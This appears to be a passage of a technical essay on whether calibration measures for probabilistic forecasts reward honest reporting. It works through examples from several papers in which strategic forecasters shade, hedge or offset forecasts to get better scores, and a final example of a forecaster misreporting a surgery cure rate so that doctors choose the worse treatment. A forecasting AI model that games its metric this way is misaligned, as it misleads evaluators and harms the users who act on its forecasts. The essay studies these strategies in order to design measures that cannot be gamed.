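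A measure that gives everyone 0 is perfectly truthful but useless, so Haghtalab and colleagues add two conditions. Completeness requires a small penalty for correct forecasts. A forecaster who says 0 or 1 in every round and is always right must get exactly 0, and one who says p for independent events that each have probability p must get an expected penalty that grows more slowly than T. Soundness requires a large penalty for clearly wrong forecasts. The penalty must be proportional to T for a forecaster who says 0 or 1 and is always wrong, and for one who keeps saying p when the probability is some other number.

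These conditions are mild because they cover only forecasters who always give the same number, are always right, or are always wrong. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) also requires the penalty for a perfectly calibrated record to grow more slowly than T.

### A perfect score for misreporting

Suppose the rounds come in blocks of three. In each block, a fair coin decides the first event, the second event never happens and the third always does. The honest forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. The 0s and 1s are always right, so only the coin tosses add to the ECE. In 10,000 blocks, or 30,000 rounds, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 40, so the honest forecaster's ECE is about 40. For T rounds it is about 0.23√T.

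A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the coin toss. If it lands heads, the forecaster says 0.5 again in the second round, knowing that the event won't happen, and then 1 in the third. If it lands tails, the forecaster says 0 in the second round and 0.5 in the third, knowing that the event will happen. In either case, the forecaster says 0.5 twice in the block and the event happens on one of those two occasions, so the record is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.

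If the events are rainy days, the strategy that earns this perfect score increases the users' losses. With honest forecasts, the organiser spends 0.6 per block, for one marquee on the coin-toss day and one on the wet day. With the strategic forecasts, the organiser spends 0.75 on average, because after every wet coin-toss day they put up a marquee on a day that the forecaster knows will be dry. The picnicker's average loss rises from 1.2 to 1.35, because after every dry coin-toss day they get soaked on a day that the forecaster knows will be wet. Over 10,000 blocks, each user loses 1,500 more than with the honest forecaster, even though the honest forecaster has the worse ECE, at 40. The Brier score does penalise the strategy, doubling from 0.25 to 0.5 per block.

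The honest forecaster's ECE grows in proportion to T if the coins in the example, instead of being fair, have slightly different chances of heads, all between 0.25 and 0.75. Each honest forecast for a coin then appears only once and is at least 0.25 away from its outcome, so the honest ECE is at least T/12. The strategic forecaster says 0.5 for every coin, repairs the record as before and still gets 0. The per-round CDL is at least the square of the per-round ECE, so the honest forecaster's total CDL is at least T/144, while the strategic forecaster's is 0.

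These examples need rounds in which the forecaster is certain of the outcome, but Haghtalab and colleagues show that misreporting also helps on more ordinary events. They consider the smooth calibration error on independent events whose probabilities aren't too close to 0 or 1. This measure multiplies each difference between outcome and forecast by a weight between −1 and 1 and adds up the results. The error is the largest total that any weights can produce if they change no faster than the forecast does. For any T such events, an honest forecaster's error is of order √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to order (ln T)^1.5. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 against about 50.

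The method extends one that Qiao and Zheng devised for fair coins. Suppose the forecaster says 0.5 for the first 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, which happen to contain 35 more heads than expected. The forecaster then says 0.537, which is slightly too high, so each further toss reduces the surplus by 0.037 on average. After roughly 900 tosses the surplus is gone, and the forecaster starts again with the remaining tosses. The record now has a surplus of 35 at 0.5 and a deficit of 35 at 0.537. But the two forecasts are so close that their weights can differ by at most 0.037, so together they add only about 35 × 0.037 = 1.3 to the error. Honest forecasts of 0.5 throughout would give an average error of about 40.

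### How the measures compare

The table lists the gaps that Haghtalab and colleagues proved, as totals over T rounds. The distance from calibration is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. The interval calibration error groups nearby forecasts and adds a penalty for wide groups. The Laplace-kernel error is a variant of the smooth calibration error that uses a different family of weights.

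| Measure | Complete? | Sound? | Strategic forecaster | Honest forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | yes | yes | 0 | order T |
| Largest swap regret (CDL) | yes | yes | 0 | order T |
| Smooth calibration error | yes | yes | 0 | order √T |
| Distance from calibration | yes | yes | 0 | order √T |
| Interval calibration error | yes | yes | 0 | order √T |
| Laplace-kernel error | yes | yes | 0 | order √T |
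| U-calibration error | yes | yes | at most a constant | order √T |
| Total loss under a proper scoring rule | no | yes | no better than honest | lowest possible |

Forecasters who see no outcomes until the end can lower most of these errors more simply by reporting the same number every time. The ECE adds up the absolute gaps between the predicted and actual number of events at each forecast value. If the forecaster instead announces the average of the same forecasts in every round, there is only one gap, in which the old ones can partly cancel out, so the ECE can't rise. Hartline and colleagues prove the same for the smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration. These results hold for any sequence of outcomes, so the forecaster takes no risk. The forecaster doesn't even need the exact average. When events have many different probabilities, all close to 0.5, a forecaster who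 always says slightly more than 0.5 has a lower ECE than an honest one.

Only proper scoring rules are truthful. The total loss is a sum with one term per round, and each report affects only its own term. Reporting the true probability always minimises the expected value of the next term, so a forecaster never gains by misreporting to make up for earlier rounds.

The same sum is why proper scoring rules aren't complete. A forecaster who says 0.5 for each of T fair coin flips is correct every time but gets a Brier total of about T/4. Every other proper rule with penalties between 0 and 1 has the same problem, unless its penalties are always zero. For some probability strictly between 0 and 1, the rule penalizes a correct forecast on at least one outcome, and that outcome keeps happening. The total therefore depends on how unpredictable the events were as well as how wrong the forecasts were.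 A forecaster who wrongly says 0.2 for events with a true chance of 0.05 averages a Brier score of 0.07 per round, much better than the honest coin forecaster's 0.25. The Brier score rewards honesty when forecasters predict the same events, but you can't tell from one forecaster's total whether the forecasts were right.

Completeness also rules out adding √T to every forecaster's smooth calibration error. This would prevent any strategy from beating honesty by more than a constant factor, because an honest forecaster's error is never more than order √T. But a forecaster who predicted every outcome correctly would then get √T instead of 0.

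### Honest for every user, but not for the unluckiest one

Honest forecasting is the best policy under each bounded proper scoring rule. The U-calibration error is the largest regret over all these rules, and whether honesty is also best under that measure depends on when the evaluator takes the maximum.

For any rule ℓ,

expected regret = expected total penalty of the forecasts − expected total penalty of the base rate.

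The base rate depends only on the outcomes, so if the forecasts don't change the outcomes, the second term is the same whatever the forecaster says. Honesty minimises the first term. The honest forecaster's expected regret is therefore no higher than any strategic forecaster's under every rule, and neither is its maximum across the rules. This maximum expected regret would be a truthful measure if an evaluator could observe it.

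The evaluator can't observe an average over all the ways the outcomes might have turned out, because a record contains only one of them. The U-calibration error of Kleinberg and colleagues is computed from that one record, so it includes the bad luck of whichever user fared worst.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and the true chance is 0.2 in the first half and 0.8 in the second. At a threshold just above 0.2, an honest forecaster's regret is twice the difference between the number of events in the first half and the 1,000 expected. This is zero on average, but typically about 57 above or below zero. Regret at a threshold just below 0.8 varies in the same way with the number of events in the second half. At thresholds between these two, the expected regret is negative. Essentially no user expects to lose anything, and the maximum expected regret is zero. But the V-calibration error is the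 largest regret at any threshold on the actual record. Here that is the larger of the regrets at the two thresholds, or zero if both are negative, and it averages about 39.

An evaluator could not subtract the luck afterwards either, because a regret of 60 at a threshold just above 0.2 could come from an honest forecaster with ordinary bad luck or from a forecaster who says 0.2 when the chance is really 0.206. With many records of the same kind, the evaluator could average the regret at each threshold before taking the maximum, which would bring the result closer to the truthful quantity.

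A strategic forecaster can reduce U-calibration error by moving forecasts towards the middle, offsetting earlier errors or, in some artificial cases, avoiding tiny differences between forecasts.

### Hedging

In the example with chances of 0.2 and 0.8, Qiao and Zhao have the strategic forecaster say 0.4 and 0.6 instead. In the first half, the threshold that could cause regret is now just above 0.4, and a user with that threshold has positive regret only if more than 2,000 of the 5,000 events happen. The expected number is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 28, so the count would have to be about 35 standard deviations too high. The second half is symmetric. The U-calibration error is therefore exactly zero unless such an extreme deviation occurs, and its expected value shrinks exponentially as T grows, while the honest forecaster's is of order √T.

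Exaggerating the uncertainty in this way harms both decision-makers. With honest forecasts, the organiser skips the marquee in the first half and loses 0.2 a day on average. With a forecast of 0.4, the organiser hires one for 0.3 a day. In the second half, the picnicker would stay in at a forecast of 0.8, but goes out at 0.6 and loses 0.8 a day on average instead of 0.7. Each of them loses 500 more over the 10,000 days. Their regret against the base rate of 0.5 is still zero, because both now do every day exactly what they would have done with that forecast.

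The Brier score penalizes the shading. Each forecast is 0.2 away from the true probability, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected penalty per round, or 400 in total.

A forecaster can shade forecasts in a single direction without raising the U-calibration error. Qiao and Zhao give a two-round record, repeated any number of times, in which a non-event follows a forecast of 0 and an event follows a forecast of 0.75. The U-calibration error is zero, although the forecasts add up to T/8 fewer events than actually happened. A forecaster who is certain of an event can therefore say 0.75 without increasing the error. If the forecaster also says 0.75 for events that really have that chance, the certain events can offset the shortfall when fewer than 75% of the others happen.

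The gap remains when Qiao and Zhao add a random amount to each true probability, so that the probabilities spread out around 0.2 and 0.8. Random deviations between outcomes and honest forecasts then spread across many forecast values, which lowers the honest forecaster's error, but that error is still at least of order T^(1/3). Forecasting 0.4 and 0.6 still gives an exponentially small error.

### Repairing earlier errors

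The blocks of three don't produce a gap for U-calibration. The honest forecaster's error on them is zero, because users with any threshold between 0 and 1 gain far more from the correct forecasts of 0 and 1 than they can lose through bad luck in the coin tosses. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore use T/2 fair coin tosses followed by T/2 events that are certain to happen.

The honest forecaster predicts 0.5 for each coin toss and 1 afterwards. About three quarters of all the events happen, so a user with a threshold just above 0.5 who acted on the base rate would always bet on the event. A user with the same threshold who follows the forecasts bets against it during the coin tosses, and regrets this if there are more heads than tails. The forecaster's V-calibration error averages about 28 over 10,000 rounds.

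The strategic forecaster says 0.625 for the coin tosses. After 5,000 tosses, the forecasts sum to 3,125, but only about 2,500 events have happened. The forecaster then keeps saying 0.625 for events that are certain, and each one reduces the shortfall by 0.375. After about 1,670 of these, the two totals match, and the forecaster says 1 for the rest. The U-calibration error is then at most 4, except with exponentially small probability. Saying 0.5 at first would not work, because only certain non-events could cancel a surplus of heads, and there are none. The forecaster starts too high because the later certain events can cancel that error.

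### Exploiting a jump at a threshold

As the nudged forecasts of 0.5 showed, the U-calibration error can jump when forecasts move slightly across a user's threshold. Qiao and Zhao construct events for which an honest forecaster's predictions fall on the higher-error side of such a jump in every round.

The event has a chance of 0.5 in the first round. The chance goes up after each event and down after each non-event. Each step is half the size of the one before, and all the steps together add up to less than 0.001. The chances therefore close in on a final number. Because the later steps are too small to undo an earlier one, every forecast below that number was followed by an event, and every forecast above it by a non-event. If the forecaster is honest, a user whose threshold is the final number bets wrongly in every round. The honest forecaster's V-calibration error over T = 10,000 rounds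 is about 5,000, while a forecaster who says 0.5 throughout gets about 80. The first error is of order T and the second of order √T.

Nobody could have identified the unlucky user in advance, because the final number depends on how all the events turn out. Any user whose threshold is chosen beforehand does at least as well on average with the honest forecasts as with a constant 0.5. The honest forecaster's maximum expected regret is therefore also at most about 80, and almost all of the 5,000 comes from choosing the user after the outcomes are known.

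The construction is artificial. After 30 rounds, the chances change by less than a trillionth at a time, and each change has to depend on the previous outcome. Qiao and Zhao point out that the problem largely goes away if nature can't set probabilities so precisely. An otherwise honest forecaster who rounds to whole percentages would also avoid the problem by saying 0.50 every time.

### How much should this worry an evaluator?

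The U-calibration error still accurately describes a finished record when forecasters use these strategies. If the hedging forecaster gets zero, no user did worse than they would have by acting on the base rate. The strategies become a problem when the evaluator uses the error to pay forecasters or to choose between them.

Even then, most of the gains are about as large as sampling noise. Over 10,000 rounds, a forecaster gains about 28 by repairing earlier errors and about 39 by hedging, which is less than 0.004 per round. Two honest forecasters of independent events can easily differ by that much through luck. But if honest and strategic forecasters compete for the lowest U-calibration error, a strategic one will usually win.

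Hedging is the most practical of the strategies because it doesn't require events that the forecaster is certain about. It also requires little shading. In the example with chances of 0.2 and 0.8, reporting 0.22 and 0.78 reduces the average V-calibration error from about 39 to less than 0.01, while worsening the Brier score by 0.0004 per round. Users would barely notice this much shading, and a forecaster who wants only a low error has no reason to shade further. However, the error is practically the same for 0.22 as for 0.4, so a forecaster who shades much more, out of caution or laziness, isn't penalized for it.

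All of this assumes a forecaster who knows the probabilities, at least roughly, and cares more about the measure than about the users. A weather service that values its public's trust may never be tempted to misreport. Gokul and colleagues prove that every complete and sound measure for sequential forecasts leaves something to gain from misreporting, even when the events are independent. But the gain they prove unavoidable shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and some newer measures come close to a perfect incentive for honesty.

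The ECE is a more serious case because its gap can be of order T and it can mislead evaluators even when nobody is trying to game it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, point out that the usual remedy, grouping forecasts into bins, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With n forecasts in m bins, an honest forecaster has a per-round error of about √(m/n) by chance, while a forecaster who always gives the same forecast uses one bin and has an error of about 1/√n. With 10,000 forecasts and 100 bins, that is 0.1 against 0.01, ignoring constants. An evaluator who picks the model with the lowest error may therefore pick one whose forecasts are less informative about each case, even though every model reported its best estimate.

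Lu and colleagues observed a related effect in image classifiers of the same design, trained on different subsets of a standard collection of pictures in 100 categories. They measured each model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence in its top answer and its accuracy. When they changed the number of bins from 2,000 to 5, the relationship between this error and the quality of the predictions reversed, although the models and their forecasts stayed the same.

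## Can one measure both reward honesty and protect users?

Forecasters can cancel past errors under most calibration measures because they know that every round will count. Haghtalab and colleagues remove that certainty by scoring a random half of the rounds. To compute their subsampled smooth calibration error, an evaluator tosses a fair coin for each round, keeps the rounds that come up heads, and finds the smooth calibration error of those rounds alone. The penalty is the average over all possible sets S of kept rounds:

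penalty = average over S of the largest Σ f(p)(x − p), summed over the rounds in S,

where f is any weighting that the smooth calibration error allows.

### Scoring a random half of the rounds

In the earlier example with blocks of three rounds, the strategic forecaster balances each coin toss with a round whose outcome is certain. Over 10,000 blocks, this forecaster's smooth calibration error is 0, and the honest forecaster's is about 40.

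With subsampling, the evaluator keeps exactly one round of a balancing pair half of the time. When that happens, the block adds 0.5 or −0.5 to the total, and otherwise it adds nothing. For the honest forecaster, the evaluator keeps the coin toss half of the time, and a kept toss also adds 0.5 or −0.5. The two totals have the same distribution, so both forecasters expect a penalty of about 28 and the balancing strategy gains nothing.

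Misreporting can still help a little on other events. For 10,000 fair coin tosses, the honest forecaster again expects a penalty of about 28. A forecaster whose errors somehow canceled out over the full record would still expect a penalty of about 20 from the random selection alone. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant times the lowest that any strategy can achieve, whether or not the events are independent.

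The proof compares both forecasters' penalties with the uncertainty in the events, measured as the sum of p(1 − p) over the true probabilities p. Whatever the forecast, the outcome is at least 0.5 away from it with probability at least p(1 − p). The evaluator randomly keeps or drops the error from each such miss, so N misses produce a random imbalance of order √N, whatever the forecaster's strategy. The honest forecaster's penalty is of the same order.

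The last step is difficult when the uncertainty of later events depends on earlier outcomes. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk that a player can stop at any time. The player may stop just after a lucky run, so a walk stopped after t steps may have gone much further than √t. They therefore divide time into stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps. The player enters each stretch without knowing its steps, so the walk moves on average at most a constant times the square root of the stretch's length. Adding up the stretches shows that the average distance is at most a constant times the average square root of the stopping time.

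The measure is complete and sound, although it can give a perfectly calibrated record a penalty of order √T instead of 0. A forecaster can keep the penalty to O(√T) against any adversary without randomising, which is impossible for the ECE.

But it does not protect users. The earlier forecaster, who says 0.4999 before every event and 0.5001 before every non-event, misleads a user with a threshold of 0.5 in every round. Over 5,000 events and 5,000 non-events, this user's regret is 5,000, but the penalty is about 20 because the errors nearly cancel. An honest forecaster expects a larger penalty when forecasting the same number of coin tosses.

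### The conflict between honesty and protection

Qiao and Zhao prove that every complete measure that bounds all users' regret must be discontinuous at records like this one. If the forecaster had said 0.5 in all 10,000 rounds, the record would have been perfectly calibrated, and completeness would require a small penalty. For the nudged forecasts, a bound on regret requires a penalty of order T, however small the nudges are.

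The jump also removes the incentive for honesty. In the binary-search construction, where honest forecasters score badly under U-calibration, each event changes the chance of the next one. The first four rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Chance of the event | Outcome | Change in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | event | +0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.5005 | non-event | −0.00025 |
| 3 | 0.50025 | event | +0.000125 |
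| 4 | 0.500375 | event | +0.0000625 |

Whatever happens later, the chance will stay between 0.500375 and 0.5005. As before, the chances converge to a number, and in every round an honest forecaster misleads the user whose threshold is that number. Any measure that bounds all users' regret must therefore give the honest forecaster a penalty of order T.

A forecaster who says 0.5 every time does much better. If the first step is one millionth instead of 0.0005, then over 10,000 rounds the probability of any set of outcomes differs by at most about 0.01 from its probability under fair coin tosses. Penalties can't exceed 10,000, so the expected penalty for saying 0.5 is at most about 100 higher than for fair coin tosses. For fair coin tosses, completeness requires that this penalty grow more slowly than T, and for most measures it is of order √T. So every complete measure that protects all users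 has a truthfulness gap almost as large as that of the U-calibration error.

The argument works only if probabilities are set with extreme precision, so Qiao and Zhao also study events whose probabilities carry some noise. In each round, nature chooses a distribution whose density never exceeds 1/c, such as the uniform distribution on an interval of width c, and the true probability is drawn from it. The forecaster learns the drawn probability, perhaps from side information, and an honest forecaster reports it. If c is 0.01, nature can make the probability fall between 0.50 and 0.51 but cannot set it to exactly 0.500375.

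Noise doesn't rescue the U-calibration error, because forecasters can still lower it by hedging. So Qiao and Zhao also change the measure.

### Step calibration

The step calibration error compares outcomes with the forecasts themselves. For each threshold v, the evaluator adds up outcome minus forecast over all rounds with a forecast of v or less, and the largest total in absolute value is the error:

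step calibration error = largest |Σ (x − p) over the rounds with p ≤ v|, over all v.

The V-calibration error uses the threshold v where this formula uses the forecast p, so it can be low for forecasts that err towards the middle. In the example with true chances of 0.2 and 0.8 in 5,000 rounds each, forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 almost always bring the U-calibration error to zero. But the forecasts of 0.4 predict 2,000 events in 5,000 rounds and only about 1,000 happen, so the step calibration error is about 1,000, compared with an average of about 37 for honest forecasts.

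A low step calibration error protects every user. If a user's threshold v is below the base rate, their regret under the threshold score is 2(E − vN), where N is the number of forecasts below v and E is the number of events that happened after those forecasts. Replacing vN with the sum of those forecasts can only increase the difference, because each forecast is lower than v, so the step calibration error is at least half the regret. For thresholds above the base rate, a similar argument shows that it is at least a quarter of the regret. When users with several thresholds are included, the regret of anyone with utilities between −1 and 1 is at most 8 times the step calibration error. For the organiser and the picnicker, the factor is 2.

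Qiao and Zhao show that the step calibration error is closely related to the measure used to check for Okoroafor and colleagues' proper calibration. It is always at least a third of that measure and at most equal to it.

A forecaster can keep the step calibration error to O(√(T log T)) against any adversary. Qiao and Zhao sketch a proof that follows Hart's minimax argument, but with forecasts rounded to multiples of 1/√T. The rounding errors add up to at most √T, and only about √T thresholds need checking. Chance contributes an error of order √T at each threshold, and taking the largest multiplies this by only √(log T). A finer grid can increase the ECE because the errors at all the grid points add up, but in the step calibration error, positive and negative errors can cancel within each threshold's total. Qiao and Zhao also give an explicit, efficient method.

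On its own, step calibration still lets a forecaster cancel past errors, and the strategy for the blocks of three still gets a penalty of 0. Qiao and Zhao therefore apply Haghtalab and colleagues' repair, which averages the error over random halves of the rounds. This subsampled step calibration error is at least half the original, so the regret of any user with bounded utility is at most 16 times the subsampled error.

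If the events are independent, this measure is truthful up to a constant factor. This is because, when the rounds are sorted by their true probabilities, the honest forecaster's total at v moves like a random walk as v increases. For a random walk of T steps, the maximum and final distances from the starting point are both of order √T.

If the probabilities depend on earlier outcomes, the order of the rounds isn't fixed in advance, and the binary search relies on this. With noise of size c, few rounds can fall in any band much narrower than c, so these bands can't contribute large errors, and roughly 1/c wider bands remain to check. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is then at most order √log(1/c) times the best strategic one, plus a term that grows like a power of log(T/c). Ignoring constants, the factor is 2.1 for c = 0.01 and 3.7 for c = 0.000001. Qiao and Zhao prove that the √log(1/c)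 factor can't be improved for this measure.

The subsampled step calibration error also removes the reward for slight hedging. When the true chances are 0.2 and 0.8, reporting 0.22 and 0.78 nearly eliminates the V-calibration error but raises the subsampled step calibration error from about 26 to about 53.

### Exact honesty when all forecasts come first

If a measure is truthful only up to a constant factor, a forecaster may still be able to lower the penalty by misreporting, for example from 28 to 20. Hartline and colleagues remove this incentive in the batch setting when the events are independent. Their averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) is the first measure that is perfectly truthful, complete and sound.

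To compute ATB, the evaluator picks a cut q and splits the record into rounds with forecasts below q and rounds with forecasts of q or more. In each group, the evaluator adds up forecast minus outcome and squares the total. ATB is the sum of the two squares, averaged over all cuts from 0 to 1 and divided by T².

In the ten-day record, the forecast was 0.2 on five days, one of them rainy, and 0.8 on the other five, three of them rainy. If q is between 0.2 and 0.8, the low group's total is 1 − 1 = 0 and the high group's is 4 − 3 = 1, so the squared totals add up to 1. For any other q, all ten days fall in one group with a total of 5 − 4 = 1, whose square is also 1. ATB is therefore 1/100 = 0.01.

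Honesty pays because variances of independent events add up. The average square of a random total equals the square of its average plus its variance. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of a group's total is the sum of p(1 − p) over its rounds. Adding the groups together gives the sum of p(1 − p) over the whole record, however the forecasts have grouped the rounds. Therefore

expected ATB = ATB with each outcome replaced by its true probability + Σ p(1 − p)/T².

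The second term doesn't depend on the forecasts, and the first is zero for an honest forecaster, so no other forecasts can have a lower expected penalty.

The usual binned squared error divides each group's squared total error by the group's size, which removes the incentive to forecast honestly. With ten equal groups and equally uncertain events, an honest forecaster expects ten times the penalty of one who always predicts the correct average and so uses only one group. Without the division, a forecaster gains nothing by merging groups.

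The next table gives the expected ATB for ten days, five with a true chance of rain of 0.2 and five with 0.8.

| Forecasts | Expected ATB |
|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 (honest) | 0.016 |
| 0.5 every day | 0.016 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 every day | 0.026 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.036 |

Saying 0.5 every day, which beat honesty under the ECE, ties with it under ATB, but only if the forecaster knows exactly how many days of each kind there will be. If each day is equally likely to be of either kind, the expected penalty is 0.025 for always saying 0.5 and still 0.016 for honesty. When the rounds are a random sample, as they are here, honesty is the only policy with the lowest expected penalty, and a calibrated forecaster's expected ATB is their average Brier score divided by T. So among calibrated forecasters, the more informative one does better.

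Averaging over the cuts lets two groups detect miscalibration even though errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. Any weight function that changes gradually with the forecast is a mixture of step functions, and no narrow range of cuts can dominate the mixture. As a result, ATB is at least 2/9 of the square of the smooth calibration error per round and at most 6 times that error. An evaluator can also use ATB to test calibration, because if the forecasts are calibrated, ATB is at most 1/T in at least three quarters of samples. The test can detect smooth calibration errors above a constant times 1/√T per round, which is the best rate any test can achieve, and it runs in time proportional to T. Lu and colleagues extend exact truthfulness in the batch setting to events with more than two outcomes.

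ATB does not protect users who take forecasts at face value. Over the 10,000 rounds with forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5001, a random cut falls between the two forecasts once in 5,000 rounds. ATB is therefore 0.000025, exactly the value an honest forecaster expects for 10,000 fair coin tosses. Yet the user with a threshold of 0.5 loses every bet.

A measure related to ATB does offer some protection. The variance argument holds for any grouping that depends only on the forecasts. Hartline and colleagues give the example of sorting the forecasts into k groups of equal size, with ties broken at random and k equal to about T^(1/3). Let B be the sum of the squared group totals divided by T². The total below any threshold consists of some complete groups and part of one more. The complete groups contribute at most √(kB) per round, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the partial group contributes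 at most 1/k, so the step calibration error per round is at most √(kB) + 1/k.

For calibrated forecasts of a million independent events, B averages at most 0.00000025. With 100 groups, this limits the step calibration error to about 0.015 per round and the organiser's regret to about 0.03. The limit is loose, but it holds for every user, and B gives forecasters an exact incentive to be honest.

### Exact honesty is impossible in sequence

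When outcomes arrive one at a time, the variance argument fails because forecasters can let the grouping depend on earlier outcomes. The strategy for the blocks of three produces a perfectly calibrated record, so its ATB is 0, while the honest forecaster's ATB is positive.

Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure is perfectly truthful in the sequential setting, even if the events are independent. Suppose ten fair coin tosses come before ten events that are certain to happen. Once in 1,024 times, all ten tosses turn out as non-events. The honest forecaster then has ten forecasts of 0.5 followed by non-events and ten forecasts of 1 followed by events. A strategic forecaster who sees the ten non-events keeps saying 0.5 and ends up with 20 forecasts of 0.5 and ten events, which is perfect calibration. ATB is then 0.0625 for the honest forecaster and 0 for the strategic one.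 If the tosses turn out any other way, the strategic forecaster reports honestly and gets the same score as the honest one.

In a long enough record of this kind, the same strategy works against any complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the rounds. A measure could depend on the order, so Gokul and colleagues use a more general argument. They compare two ways of generating pairs of forecasts and outcomes. In the calibrated one, the forecast is always 0.5 and the event happens half the time. In the miscalibrated one, half the time the forecast is 0.5 and the event doesn't happen, and the other half the forecast is 1 and the event happens. If the record is long enough, a complete and sound measure must give the miscalibrated pairs a higher average penalty.

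We can change a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one a round at a time, starting from the first. The average penalty is higher at the end than at the start, so changing some round m must raise it. That change affects the record only when the event happens in round m, where it moves the forecast from 0.5 to 1. So after some history of the first m − 1 rounds, forecasting 0.5 before an event must have a lower expected penalty than forecasting 1.

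Gokul and colleagues turn that history into a forecasting problem. Rounds with a forecast of 1 in the history become certain events, and rounds with a forecast of 0.5 become fair coin tosses. Round m is a certain event, and the remaining rounds are fair coin tosses. An honest forecaster says 1 in round m. A strategic forecaster does the same unless the coin tosses have reproduced the history exactly, in which case they say 0.5 and expect a lower penalty.

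Such a history may be very rare, so the gain is guaranteed only to be at least 2^(2 − T)/T times the difference between the average penalties for the two kinds of record. Gokul and colleagues use events with other probabilities instead of fair coin tosses to show that the largest gain from misreporting must shrink more slowly than 0.99^T or any other fixed exponential.

Haghtalab and colleagues' weaker version of completeness and soundness, which mainly concerns constant forecasts, doesn't avoid the problem. If the true chance is 0.75 in every round, a perfectly truthful measure can't penalise always forecasting 0.5 more than three times as heavily as always forecasting 0.75, so it can't give the right forecast a small penalty and the wrong one a large penalty. Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results in 2026.

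### Subtracting an allowance for noise

The unavoidable gain from gaming the measure may be too small to matter to evaluators, and Gokul and colleagues show how to come close to that limit. They start from a measure that forecasters can game, such as the smooth calibration error per round. Over T rounds, an honest forecaster's error is rarely much larger than 1/√T, so they subtract a somewhat larger allowance, T^(−α) with α between 0 and 1/2, and set negative results to zero. An honest forecaster then nearly always gets zero, the best possible score.

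Very rarely, an honest forecaster is unlucky enough to exceed the allowance and gets a positive penalty. If the events are nearly certain, every penalty is tiny, and a strategic forecaster's could still be many times smaller than the honest one's. To prevent this, Gokul and colleagues add a small multiple of the Brier score:

penalty = max(smooth calibration error − T^(−α), 0) + T^(−α) × average Brier score.

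No strategy can lower the expected Brier score below the honest forecaster's, so every forecaster's expected penalty includes at least that part. When the number of rounds T is large enough, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most 1 + e^(−T^(1 − 2α)/64) times that of the best strategy, even if the events depend on one another. With α = 1/4 and a million rounds, honesty raises the expected penalty by at most one part in six million. The formula also works with other starting measures, including the distance from calibration and the interval calibration error.

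Because of the allowance, the first part of the penalty can fail to detect misreporting. At a million rounds with α = 1/4, the allowance is about 0.03. A forecaster who says 0.4 and 0.6 when the true chances are 0.2 and 0.8 has a smooth calibration error of about 0.02, so the first part is zero. Only the Brier part distinguishes this forecaster from an honest one, with 0.0063 for this forecaster and 0.0051 for the honest one. More generally, if forecasters' errors are within the allowance, the penalty ranks them by Brier score alone. Raising α to 1/3 lowers the allowance to 0.01, but the bound on what a forecaster can gain under the first part is then about 0.011, which is larger than the allowance.

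The same repair doesn't work for step calibration in general. In the binary search, an honest forecaster's step calibration error is a fixed amount per round, so no allowance that shrinks as T grows can cover it.

### Which measures protect users

The table shows what each measure guarantees. The last column applies to users whose utilities are between −1 and 1 and who take the forecasts at face value.

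| Measure | Setting | Incentive for honesty | Limit on total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | sequential | within a constant factor | none |
| Subsampled step calibration error | sequential | within a constant factor for independent events, weaker with noise, none in the worst case | 16 times the measure |
| ATB | batch | exact | none |
| Squared error in k equal groups (B) | batch | exact | 8T(√(kB) + 1/k) |
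| Smooth calibration error with allowance and Brier score | sequential | nearly exact | none |

The subsampled step calibration error is also truthful within a constant factor for batch forecasts, because batch events are independent. An evaluator of batch forecasts can therefore choose between an exact incentive for honesty with a loose limit on users' regret and an approximate incentive with a tighter limit. If events depend on one another and their probabilities carry no noise, no complete measure can both protect users and give even an approximate incentive for honesty.

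The measures that don't limit regret can still help users who add noise to the forecasts, as *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* proposed. These users lose at most about the square root of the smooth calibration error per round, and all three measures limit that error. For an honest forecaster of a million fair coin tosses, ignoring constants, the subsampled smooth calibration error limits the loss per round to about 0.02, and ATB limits it to about 0.03. The measure with the allowance limits it only to about 0.18, because its first part is zero for any smooth calibration error up to 0.03.

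## What happens to honest reporting when the forecast changes what people do?

A farmer who covers trays of raisins does not affect the rain, and the evaluator sees the weather whether or not the trays are covered. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the outcome becomes known whatever the user does, the forecast does not change the outcome's probability, and the forecaster wants only the best expected score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that John McCarthy stated the second of these assumptions in 1956, when he ruled out any influence on the event by the forecaster or by the person asking for the forecast. Most later work leaves it unstated.

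### Steering a doctor to the worse treatment

Suppose surgery cures 60 percent of patients with a disease and a drug cures 10 percent. A forecaster who knows this gives a probability of cure for each treatment, and the doctor chooses the treatment with the higher forecast. Nobody learns what the other treatment would have done, so the evaluator applies the Brier score only to the forecast for the treatment the patient received.

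| Forecast for surgery | Forecast for the drug | Doctor's choice | Cures per 100 patients | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.1 (honest) | surgery | 60 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 (honest) | drug | 10 | 0.09 |

The false forecast for surgery doesn't hurt the forecaster's score, because no patient has surgery. Every patient has a forecast of 0.1 and about 10 percent recover, so the ECE, the U-calibration error and the CDL are all close to zero.

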